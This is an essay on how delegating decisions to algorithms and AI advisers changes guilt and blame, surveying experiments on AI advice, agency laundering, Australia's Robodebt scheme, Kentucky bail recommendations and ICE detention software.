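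People's reported sense of control and indirect measures of it can give opposite results. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes two online experiments, with 123 and 102 people, in which participants had to stop a growing shape before it turned red and they lost points. Some played with Bobby, a smiling digital face programmed to step in if the shape grew dangerously large. When Bobby could act, people said they felt less in control, but the indirect measure suggested a stronger sense of agency. An artificial partner that only watched did not have this effect.

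Nobody was harmed in this game, so its results may have little bearing on guilt. But they suggest that people respond more to a machine's power to act than to its presence. They also show that people can report feeling less in control even when the indirect measure doesn't detect a drop.

### Advice about killing and other moral choices

People may also cause more harm simply because they believe a machine that is wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a drone warfare simulation. Participants saw eight pictures of places for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, chose again, and decided whether to fire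 a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

The robot's opinions were random, though participants did not know this. It told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs. In the first experiment, the 135 participants' first answers were right 72 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58 percent of cases and their decision about killing in 62 percent. Their accuracy in those cases fell to 54 percent, barely better than chance.

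Participants did not follow the robot blindly, since they changed their answers less often when they were right than when they were wrong. If the rates had been equal, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. People who had first identified civilians were also less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill. Those who deferred to the robot were no more confident afterwards than before. But people who thought the robot was more intelligent followed it more often, so trust in its competence probably explains much of the effect.

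Holbrook and colleagues measured decisions and errors, but not whether people felt less responsible. They did not compare the robot with a human adviser, and a robot that was usually right would have made the same people more accurate. The experiment shows the danger of misplaced trust, and making people feel guiltier might not help, because an anxious person who is unsure what they saw may rely on the robot even more.

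People seem to give moral advice much weight only when it comes with reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), Venerina, Koch and colleagues gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some answered without any advice. Others first heard opinions from people on a video call or from what they took to be an AI. The people on the call worked for the researchers and followed a script. The "AI" was recordings in a robotic voice, which either gave only an answer or added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the advice deliberately went against what most people think is right.

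The AI's answers without reasons moved people's judgements least. Its answers with reasons moved them significantly more, about as much as the human majority did. The researchers describe their conformity score as closeness to the answers of people who had no advice, which would reverse the finding if taken literally. But the interviews support the researchers' interpretation. People who heard no reasons tended to dismiss the AI as badly trained, and one called it a "soulless machine".

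The AI that gave reasons may also have changed people's minds more deeply than the human majority did. Participants gave each answer aloud and wrote it down privately. Among those who faced the human majority, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with under 3 percent in both AI groups. Many people agreed with the majority in public but kept their own view in private, and in interviews some mentioned a fear of being judged. One participant who had heard the AI's answers without reasons said that a crowd might judge them, but an AI could do nothing to them.

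The researchers did not measure how responsible people felt, but in interviews they asked whether people felt their final answers were their own. People who had heard the AI's reasons described it as a guide or a hint and still regarded the decision as theirs. The interviews were short and included about 20 people from each group, so they can only suggest how common that feeling is. If it is common, a machine can change someone's moral judgement without making them feel any less responsible for it. An official in that position would sincerely claim the decision as their own rather than blame the machine.

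## Whom others blame, and when delegation hides responsibility

An official with an untroubled conscience may still hold back for fear of how others will react. After the airline AirBerlin went bankrupt in 2017, ticket prices on German domestic flights rose sharply, and its larger rival Lufthansa blamed an automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that companies "can't hide behind algorithms", as Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) recount in *Hiding Behind Machines*. He presumably meant that they shouldn't escape blame this way, but whether they do depends on how onlookers react, and experiments on this conflict.

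### Punishing people who followed selfish advice

The largest experiment with real money is in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025). Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset programme. Some first read written advice from a person or GPT-4 urging one of the two choices. Then 633 Americans received 70 points each and could spend up to 20 to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

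| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishing it |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish advice from a person | 4.35 |
| Selfish advice from the AI | 4.33 |
| Generous advice from a person | 6.21 |
| Generous advice from the AI | 6.03 |

Following selfish advice cut the punishment by about a fifth, whoever wrote it. Given the sample size, any real difference between the two kinds of selfish advice is probably under a third of a point. People who ignored generous advice did worse than people who had no advice at all. The average selfish player with no advice lost 16 of their 100 points, and so still finished with 84, compared with the 60 they would have kept by sharing.

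The punishers also divided responsibility between decision-maker and adviser on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave a human adviser 38 and the AI 36 when the decision-maker had followed selfish advice. So people held the decision-maker slightly more responsible for following a machine, but didn't punish them more. Leib and colleagues wondered whether the gap came from people who didn't take punishing seriously, but the 155 participants who never spent a point divided responsibility similarly to the 478 who did.

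The question about responsibility made people think about the adviser, but they could punish only the decision-maker, which may explain the mismatch. The punishers never read the advice and knew only which choice it favoured, so the experiment can't show how much a well-argued recommendation would excuse the decision-maker. It does suggest that a bad adviser offers some protection from blame, and that a human adviser offers as much as a machine.

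### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

People seem less angry about discrimination when software does it. In the main experiment of *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either a personnel specialist or an algorithm gave women lower ratings. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist gave the ratings and 61 when the algorithm did.

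Bigman and colleagues think this is because people see less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings. Participants rated the specialist's prejudice at 75 and the algorithm's at 59, and that gap statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. A later experiment tested this by changing who had written the software. When the programmers came from a company known for treating women badly, people were as outraged as they were at a human. When they came from a company run by women that paid everyone equally, outrage fell well below the level for an algorithm with no stated author.

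Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology firms, those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at humans and their outrage at machines.

In two of the experiments, Bigman and colleagues found no significant difference in outrage in their first sample and then recruited more people, which makes a false positive more likely. But they announced the extra recruitment in advance, the results remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and five further studies of race, age and sex discrimination found differences in the same direction. The effect is probably real, at least for invented stories about hiring.

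It is less clear whether using an algorithm protects the company. In one experiment, before people learned of any discrimination, they rated their anger at a company for screening applicants with an algorithm at 24 out of 100, compared with 11 for using a person. After they learned of the discrimination, the ratings rose to 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, participants compared two companies and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly. People were also less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated, which may matter more to the company than public anger.

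*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) directly conflicts with the finding about prejudice. In its four studies, with 1,252 people in all, participants saw an algorithm as more sexist than a person who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects. The later result comes from a short conference abstract that doesn't explain the disagreement, so the larger set of experiments deserves more weight, though not full confidence.

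### Blame for the person who handed over the task

People may be less angry at an algorithm than at a human, but still blame the person who chose it just as much. Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each solved ten visual puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. The substitute was either another participant or an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could then raise or lower the payment of the person who had made this choice about their own bonus.

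After a failure, people who had used their own answers received a reward of 7.3 points, almost the same as the 8.3 points for people who had delegated to a human. In the comparison with an algorithm, people who had delegated received 13.0 points and those who had used their own answers received 8.5, a statistically significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that delegators shifted blame to machines but not to people.

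They didn't compare the two kinds of delegator directly, though. Their published averages and spreads give a gap of 4.7 points with a standard error of about 3.8, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Participants also didn't seem to expect any leniency. About 56 percent delegated to the machine and 46 percent to a person, a difference that could also be due to chance. The best predictor of delegating was how badly people thought they had done on the puzzles.

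Onlookers, however, tend to hold a person more responsible when their teammate is a machine. The bank studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* also asked outsiders to judge an employee whose two-member team had falsified loans or lent irresponsibly. The outsiders rated the employee's responsibility at 66 out of 100 if the teammate was an AI and 51 if it was a colleague. The stories gave no reason to think that the employee had caused the harm.

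Blame also seems to depend on who carries out the act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used stories in which a person and an AI both contributed to a hacking attack, and swapped their roles in some versions. In the stories with a medium level of autonomy, participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking.

These results fit together fairly well if people blame whoever was free to act otherwise. A person who hands a whole task to a machine is less directly involved in the act and may be blamed somewhat less. A person who acts on a machine's advice still performs the act, and the advice excuses them no more than a colleague's would. In a human-machine team, the human appears to be the only member with a choice. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment has tested all three arrangements with the same people and the same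 harm.

Onlookers are harder to mislead when they can see what the person asked for. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026), 600 people told a human or an AI agent how strongly to put profit before accuracy when reporting die rolls, with a charity's money at risk. Another 300 people read these instructions and could pay to flag one, which cancelled the gain and gave it to the charity. They flagged greedier instructions more often, and it made no difference whether a human or an AI had received them. Because people had given the AI greedier instructions, those were flagged more often, which cancelled all of the extra harm from delegating to machines.

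Purcell's observers could read the instruction, but a tenant whose rent has gone up or a passenger with an expensive ticket sees only the price.

### Agency laundering

Critics often say that companies and governments use algorithms to launder responsibility. The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, give the accusation a precise meaning. They compare it with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of an honest business until nobody can tell where it came from. A person launders agency when all five of these conditions hold:

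1. The person is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They arrange for something else, such as a machine, a procedure or a committee, to help cause what happens in that area.
3. They present it, openly or by implication, as having qualities that matter morally, such as being neutral or reliable.
4. By doing so, they hide how far they caused the result themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to give a proper account of events for which they are responsible.

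Their main example doesn't involve a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish courses on phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed was released when things burned. She has the power to do it herself but doesn't want to face the phlogiston experts, so she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows will vote for abolition. When the experts complain, she says the committee decided.

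Abolishing the courses may well have been right. Rubel and colleagues object that the people she works with can no longer ask for her reasons, because the committee seems to have supplied them. They think being responsible for something means owing the people it affects an explanation, which she has avoided giving. So people can launder responsibility even for a good decision, and they can cause terrible harm without doing so.

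In a second version of the story, she appoints the same kind of committee because she believes that departments should govern themselves, though she knows how it will probably vote. This is honest delegation. She only has to explain why she let a committee decide, and she can do that truthfully.

Machines make the third condition easier to meet. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found in five studies that people rated AI more favourably than humans at enforcing moral rules that somebody else had already set. Participants thought that an AI had no ulterior motives. They may be right about the software, but the people who chose it and set its rules can have ulterior motives.

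### When nobody is to blame, or the wrong person is

Two other ideas about blame and machines are easy to confuse with laundering. One is the *responsibility gap*, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. Some machines change their own rules as they learn, so nobody can predict or control what they will do. Matthias argued that it may then be a mistake to blame anyone. One of his examples is a robot toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home.

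Rubel and colleagues don't rule out such gaps, but they point to choices people made earlier. Suppose the manufacturer sold the toy without properly testing whether it could knock over a toddler. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that particular fall, but it could have run the tests, and it owes parents an explanation of why it didn't. If it says that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do, it uses the idea of a responsibility gap to launder its own decision.

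The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the human operator nearest to a machine takes the blame for an accident they could hardly have prevented, which protects the company and the technology. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The supervisors of the simulated delivery drone would be an example if a court held them responsible for the tenth flight, which crashed whatever they did.

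The bank studies suggest that onlookers would readily make this mistake. A crumple zone can also complete the laundering of responsibility. Once the people in charge have hidden their part in a decision, the public still wants someone to blame and may easily settle on the person at the counter.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a government programme to find and recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services developed it, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later public inquiry.

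The calculation was simple enough to do by hand. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had told Centrelink, the benefits agency. But benefits depended on income in each fortnight, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims $600 a fortnight for the other half, and truthfully reports no income. Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the calculation produces a debt of $500 for each fortnight she claimed, or $6,500 in total, even though she owes nothing.

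This is bias without noise, and it tended to create false debts because people mostly claim benefits when they are earning least. By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, Mortgage Business reports. It collected more than $750 million of that from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

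The Robodebt inquiry heard that public servants had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. Community Legal Centres Australia notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the scheme carried on until 2019. That year the Federal Court ruled it unlawful. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

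The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, published her report on Robodebt in July 2023. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she calls income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and describes "dishonesty and collusion" to stop the scheme's lack of legal foundation from coming to light. Elsewhere in the report, she calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage the government quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

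Robodebt clearly meets three of the five conditions for laundering. Ministers and senior officials were responsible for how the government recovered benefits, their use of income averaging helped cause the debts, and the collusion Holmes describes is the opposite of a proper account. The other two conditions take more interpretation. The notices compared a person's tax record with their benefit record, which made a discrepancy look like a neutral finding about that person, even though it often existed only because the government had chosen to average their income.

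Automation doesn't fully explain the concealment, though, because officials can keep legal doubts quiet just as well when clerks calculate the debts. Automation mattered at least as much for the number of notices, since staff checking every case by hand would have struggled to issue 20,000 a week.

In Holmes's account of Robodebt, public servants went to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". The scheme was not meant to correct the judgement of angry or exhausted clerks, so it is poor evidence on whether a sound rule would do better than an angry official. But it had none of the emotional faults that machines are supposed to remove, and it still harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

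### When it is fair to feel relieved

People who feel less guilty because of a machine are not always hiding something. If a hospital tested its dosing program properly and a patient still reacts badly to a correct dose, the nurse who followed the program has little reason to feel guilty. Somebody at the hospital chose the program, can say why, and can change it. The nurse's guilt does the patient no good, and it may drive a careful person out of the job.

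In a Wisconsin case, delegation came close to hiding responsibility. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge had its report and gave him a sentence in the maximum range. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons, including Loomis's behaviour under earlier supervision. The court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

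Rubel and colleagues think that this ruling prevents laundering, because the judge must still explain the sentence. If he had simply written that he agreed with the score, they would call it laundering even if the sentence had been the same. They admit that a judge might follow the score and make up the other reasons afterwards, in which case his explanation would hide the machine's influence. A duty to give reasons works only as well as the reasons are honest. (How far a recommendation shields judges from blame in practice is a separate question.)

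The Houston school district didn't give teachers even that much. It used a private company's software to rate them by their pupils' test results, and in the first three years it pushed out between 20 and 25 percent of those rated ineffective. Teachers couldn't check their scores because the method was secret. The district told them it wouldn't correct a mistake in one score, since that would mean paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher and might change other teachers' scores. A federal court agreed that this violated the teachers' right to due process.

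Following a procedure fairly relieves someone of blame only if they can point to a person who can give the true reasons for choosing it and will change it if it turns out to be wrong. Otherwise, the procedure hides who is responsible. The nurse can point to the hospital. In Houston, the formula was secret and those in charge refused to correct it. Under Robodebt, officials had reason to know that the method was unlawful and kept using it. Not knowing that a procedure is wrong excuses only people who couldn't reasonably have found out.

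People's true reasons for delegating are hard to check from outside, because the scheming head of department and the democratic one may appoint the same committee and give the same speech. Their behaviour when things go wrong is easier to see. If the committee unexpectedly voted to keep phlogiston, the democratic head would let the vote stand, and the scheming head would probably appoint new members.

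## How a recommendation shields judges from blame: bail in Kentucky

In the laboratory, players who followed selfish advice lost about a fifth less in punishment than players who were selfish without advice. A judge deciding whether to jail someone before trial has much more at stake than these players. Kentucky's 2011 change to its bail law shows how judges behave when the state gives them a recommendation they can cite.

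### Mistakes that people can see

In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White couldn't pay, so he spent the next 83 days in jail awaiting trial (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

Nobody can tell whether White would have come to court if the judge had simply sent him home. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases a defendant who then hurts someone, but nobody can see it when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because the defendant never gets the chance to show it. McKay points out that lenders have the same problem, since a bank never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

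Suppose 10 out of 100 defendants would commit a crime or miss court if released. A judge who releases all 100 makes 10 mistakes, and each can end up in the newspaper. Jailing all 100 would be a mistake in 90 cases, but nobody could identify which defendants were jailed unnecessarily.

Judges know this. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts. One described the "worst nightmare" of releasing someone on a lower bond who then hurts somebody. Judges in a southern county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision today that might put them in the paper tomorrow. Esthappan found no comparable public scrutiny of judges who had been too harsh.

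### A recommendation added to an existing score

Places usually introduce a risk score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one changed people's decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to study the recommendation by itself.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer interviewed the defendant and added up points from 12 yes-or-no questions to get a risk score. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and the lack of a verified local address added 2. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within a day the officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level, but not the points behind it, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

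On June 8, 2011, a new law began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to pay money bail first. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist used to predict risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and one as short as "flight risk" was enough.

Lawmakers wanted fewer people in jail, so they set the threshold for recommending release without money bail at 14 points. About 90 percent of cases fell below it, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a threshold of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Setting it at 2, with the same scores, would have meant recommending that judges be harsher.

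### Two theories of what a recommendation does

Albright models a judge who compares the expected cost to themselves of each choice. The following version simplifies the notation:

- p is the chance that the defendant commits a crime or misses court if released without money bail.
- M is the blame the judge gets if that happens.
- q is the chance that the defendant can't pay money bail and stays in jail.
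- J is what it costs the judge to have jailed someone.

The judge's expected loss is pM from releasing the defendant without demanding money and qJ from demanding it. The judge therefore demands money when pM > qJ, or equivalently when p > qJ/M. The model assumes that nobody blames a judge who demanded money if the defendant pays, gets out and commits a crime, because the judge looked careful. J must be more than zero, or judges would demand money from everyone.

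Suppose that half of defendants can't pay bail, and that a visible mistake is ten times as bad for the judge as jailing someone. The judge then requires money bail from anyone with more than a 5 percent chance of causing trouble. If a recommendation to release halves the blame for a visible mistake, the threshold rises to 10 percent. A defendant with an 8 percent chance is now released without having to pay, even though the judge thinks they are as risky as before.

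One theory is that a recommendation affects judges only by giving them information about the defendant. Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels, so under this theory the new law should have changed nothing. The rival theory is that a recommendation also gives judges *cover*, meaning protection from blame if they follow it. If so, M falls for low- and moderate-risk defendants, and judges should release more of them without money bail. They should treat high-risk defendants as before, because the law offered no cover for releasing them.

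McLaughlin and Spiess had already modelled people whose preferences change when they see a recommendation, but they had no data on real decisions. Albright had more than 130,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the checklist didn't change. The same law also had police issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. The study leaves those offences out because otherwise the mix of defendants would have changed at the same time as the recommendation.

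### What the judges did

Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After the law took effect, that rate rose by about 16 percentage points, or about 50 percent, relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, which barely changed. The two groups had followed similar trends before June, although the study has less than three months of data from that period. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

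High-risk defendants differ from low-risk ones in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants on either side of the threshold. A person with 13 points poses nearly the same risk as a person with 14, but only the person with 13 got the recommendation. Judges treated the two groups differently even before the law, partly because the officer called one "moderate" and the other "high", and partly because people with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. The relevant measure is therefore how much the gap grew after the law.

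| Gap in the rate of release without money bail | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the upper cutoff, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Judges released without money bail about 16 percent of people who scored 14 points, so the increase is roughly 40 percent of that rate.

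Part of the increase might come from the scores themselves. Before June 2011, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the phone call, and the new law made them discuss it. Low- and moderate-risk defendants got the same recommendation, so the gap between them could grow only if more judges were hearing the risk levels. That gap, shown in the lower line of the table, grew from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

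The recommendation alone accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points once the effect of the other 20 percent is removed, an increase of 30 to 40 percent for borderline cases. Out of 100 people close to the threshold, about 21 or 22 went home without money bail instead of 16. The 50 percent figure is an upper limit because it covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants and still includes the effect of the scores.

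The estimate of 80 percent is less certain than the rest because it is one uncertain number divided by another. If judges had actually used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would be consistent with the recommendation having had no effect at the threshold.

Albright avoids this problem in another test, which looks at people charged with a misdemeanour who had no points on the checklist, about 7 percent of cases. They had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending charges, so a judge could tell that they were low risk without hearing a score. Before the law, judges released 66 percent of them without money bail. Afterwards the rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. Judges can't have learned much from these people's risk level, so the increase must have come from the recommendation itself or from something else in the law that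 applied only to people like them.

This test also shows how cautious judges had been. Before the law took effect, a third of the people facing minor charges with nothing else against them had to pay bail or stay in jail.

### Cover, conscience or obedience

There is strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions, but weaker evidence that it did so by protecting judges from blame, because nobody measured how much blame Kentucky's judges expected. Albright says only that the results are consistent with that explanation, and several other explanations also fit.

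The recommendation may have given judges new information. They heard the word "moderate" and not a percentage, so a law that recommended releasing moderate-risk people might have led them to think that group was safer than they had assumed. This could explain decisions in borderline cases, but it is a poor explanation for decisions about people with no risk points.

Judges may also have felt less guilty. M in the formula can reflect a judge's own guilt as well as blame from other people. If a judge thinks that lawmakers share responsibility for a release that goes wrong, M falls even if no newspaper reports the case. We can't tell from bail records whether judges felt less responsible or expected less blame from others.

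Judges may instead have followed the recommendation out of obedience to the law, without fear or guilt. It was part of a statute, and a judge who privately preferred caution might still think that elected lawmakers are entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear. Having to give a reason for every override was also a small nuisance on a short phone call. A general change in attitudes towards jail is a less likely explanation, because judges didn't become more lenient with people who had 14 points.

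Some evidence from elsewhere favours blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges who face competitive partisan elections, found that they became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Shortly afterwards their decisions returned to normal. A judge's conscience and respect for the law presumably don't follow the electoral calendar, but fear of voters does. Albright also cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. (That could be fear of blame, or it could be anger carried over from another case.)

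There are also anecdotes. In New York, judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist, asked about software that flags patients as high risk, doubted that anyone could see the warning and "just let them go".

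### Why the effect faded

The main difficulty for the blame explanation is that much of the Kentucky law's early effect faded, as the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson found when she studied the law before Albright did. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020). Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

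If the recommendation protected judges as well in 2016 as in 2011, fear of blame can't explain why they stopped taking advantage of it. Esthappan summarises Stevenson's study as showing that judges' use of the tool rose, then fell as officials' initial support for it waned. That suggests some of the early effect came from attention and encouragement. Kentucky also switched to a different scoring tool in July 2013. Albright's data end just before the switch, so they cover a period when the recommendation was fairly new.

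The law may also have protected judges from blame less than they first hoped. It shields a judge from angry voters only if the voters know about it, and few people know what a bail statute says. Kentucky's judges also risked little by overriding a recommendation, since they only had to give a reason over the phone. Both explanations would lead judges back to their old habits, but no study has tested either one.

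Kentucky's experience seems fairly typical. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, write that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* notes that the recommendations are only advisory nearly everywhere. Judges often ignore them, so the tools have done little to reduce money bail or detention. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, however, 79 percent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations.

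### Taking away the recommendation to release

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) describes a change at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that was roughly the reverse of the Kentucky reform. ICE officers decide whether to detain immigrants or release them while their cases continue, and a program assesses each person's danger and flight risk. The program could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor until June 5, 2017, when ICE removed the option of recommending release. ICE also cut the program's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the program began recommending detention for more than nine people in ten.

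Releases fell from about 10 percent of decisions to about 5 percent. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, although the program now recommended detention much more often. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who tried to release someone against the recommendation.

While the program could still recommend release, officers overrode that advice well over half the time, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. This is how people behave if they fear only mistaken releases. A recommendation to release gave officers some protection, but release still felt dangerous to them. A recommendation to detain supported the choice that was already safer for them.

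But ICE officers work for the agency that wrote the program, and they could see from the new recommendations what their managers wanted. Hausman thinks their lack of independence may explain why they so rarely overrode a recommendation to detain. By contrast, judges in one criminal court study he cites overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain and only 12 percent of the recommendations to release. This is the opposite of what we would expect if they simply feared making visible mistakes.

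On the same day, ICE also changed how the program scored flight risk, so Hausman can't say how much of the fall came from the scores and how much from the missing recommendation. The evidence from Kentucky is better on that question. The immigration case does show that the effect can be to make decisions harsher, and that a software update can amount to a change in policy.

### Scores that justify a decision already made

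Interviews with judges suggest why a recommendation changes some decisions and not others. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, described cases where the victim wants the defendant locked up and the judge doesn't. "If I'm being honest, sometimes we'll use it as a justification," he said. In these cases, he tells the victim that the law and the score guide his decision.

Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When following the score would have been politically unpopular, judges said they were ruling "despite" the score, gave a brief reason and did what they preferred. They faced no political risk when they were harsher than the score suggested, but they did when they released someone against it.

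Many of these departures were sincere. Judge Garcia set aside a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. She also jailed a man with a low score who was charged with battery involving a gun with an extended magazine, which the score did not take into account. These cases don't show whether judges' exceptions are more accurate than the scores. Other judges relied on the score mainly when they were rushed. Judge Brown said that a judge who has just run into court and has no time to read the file can turn straight to the page with the score.

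These are 27 people's accounts of their own behaviour in four courts that Esthappan chose partly for convenience, so they can't show how often any of this happens. But they are consistent with Albright's results. Adding a recommendation changed decisions in Kentucky, which wouldn't have happened if judges used scores only to justify decisions they had already made. Judge Hall's account suggests a middle case, in which a judge already wants to release someone but is afraid to, and a recommendation lets the judge do it. A judge who wants to require money bail can still say "despite the score" and lose nothing, which may be why roughly half of Kentucky's low- and moderate-risk defendants didn't get the recommended decision in the first two years.

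Judge Hall's use of the score comes close to what Rubel and colleagues call laundering, because he presents his own choice as the tool's and the victim doesn't hear his reasons. But the defendant may well deserve to go home, and an angry victim's wishes are a poor guide to whether a defendant will miss court. Attributing the decision to the score can help a judge resist other people's anger.

### Which mistake people fear

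Judges setting bail expect blame for only one of the two mistakes they can make, so much of their fear of blame pushes them towards doing harm. Students who expected to justify their punishments relied less on anger and more on the evidence, but a judge who expects questions only after a release that goes wrong has a reason to jail people regardless of the evidence. The study of elections found that when judges followed more recommendations to detain, crime and missed court dates hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have done little to improve safety.

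Kentucky's recommendation weakened a fear that had made judges too harsh, at least towards people with minor charges and no points on the checklist. It is harder to tell whether judges had been too harsh towards riskier defendants, because Albright's study measures bail decisions and not what people did after their release. Some of the additional releases may have led to crimes, a risk that lawmakers had decided was worth taking.

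The same protection would do damage where fear of blame had been preventing harmful decisions. Clerks in a fraud office, for example, might hesitate to accuse people because anyone wrongly accused will complain loudly, while missed fraud goes unnoticed. A program that recommended accusations would remove their reason to hesitate, and they would accuse more people on the same evidence. A program that recommended leaving people alone unless the evidence was strong would reinforce their caution, perhaps too much. Before adopting a recommendation, an organisation would need to know which mistake its staff currently get blamed for, and whether they make too many or too few of the other kind.

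It also matters where the blame goes. McKay quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now fall on Kentucky's legislature. The legislature set the threshold in a public law, so a voter who thinks 14 points is too high can find out who voted for it and vote against them. ICE's 2017 change also moved the decision from officers to the people above them, but it did so in software. An immigrant who stayed in detention that summer would first have had to discover that the software could no longer recommend release.

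## How anger returns through thresholds and volume: target lists in Gaza

Kentucky's legislature wrote its threshold into a public law, while Israeli commanders set some of theirs on the afternoon of October 7, 2023, when soldiers were still fighting Hamas gunmen inside Israel. The officer who trusted a cold machine over a grieving soldier was comparing how each would judge one man. But people also decided how high a man's score had to be before the air force could bomb his house, how many of his neighbours could die with him, and how long anyone would spend checking his file. If they were angry when they decided, their anger affected every strike made under those rules, even though the software had no emotions.

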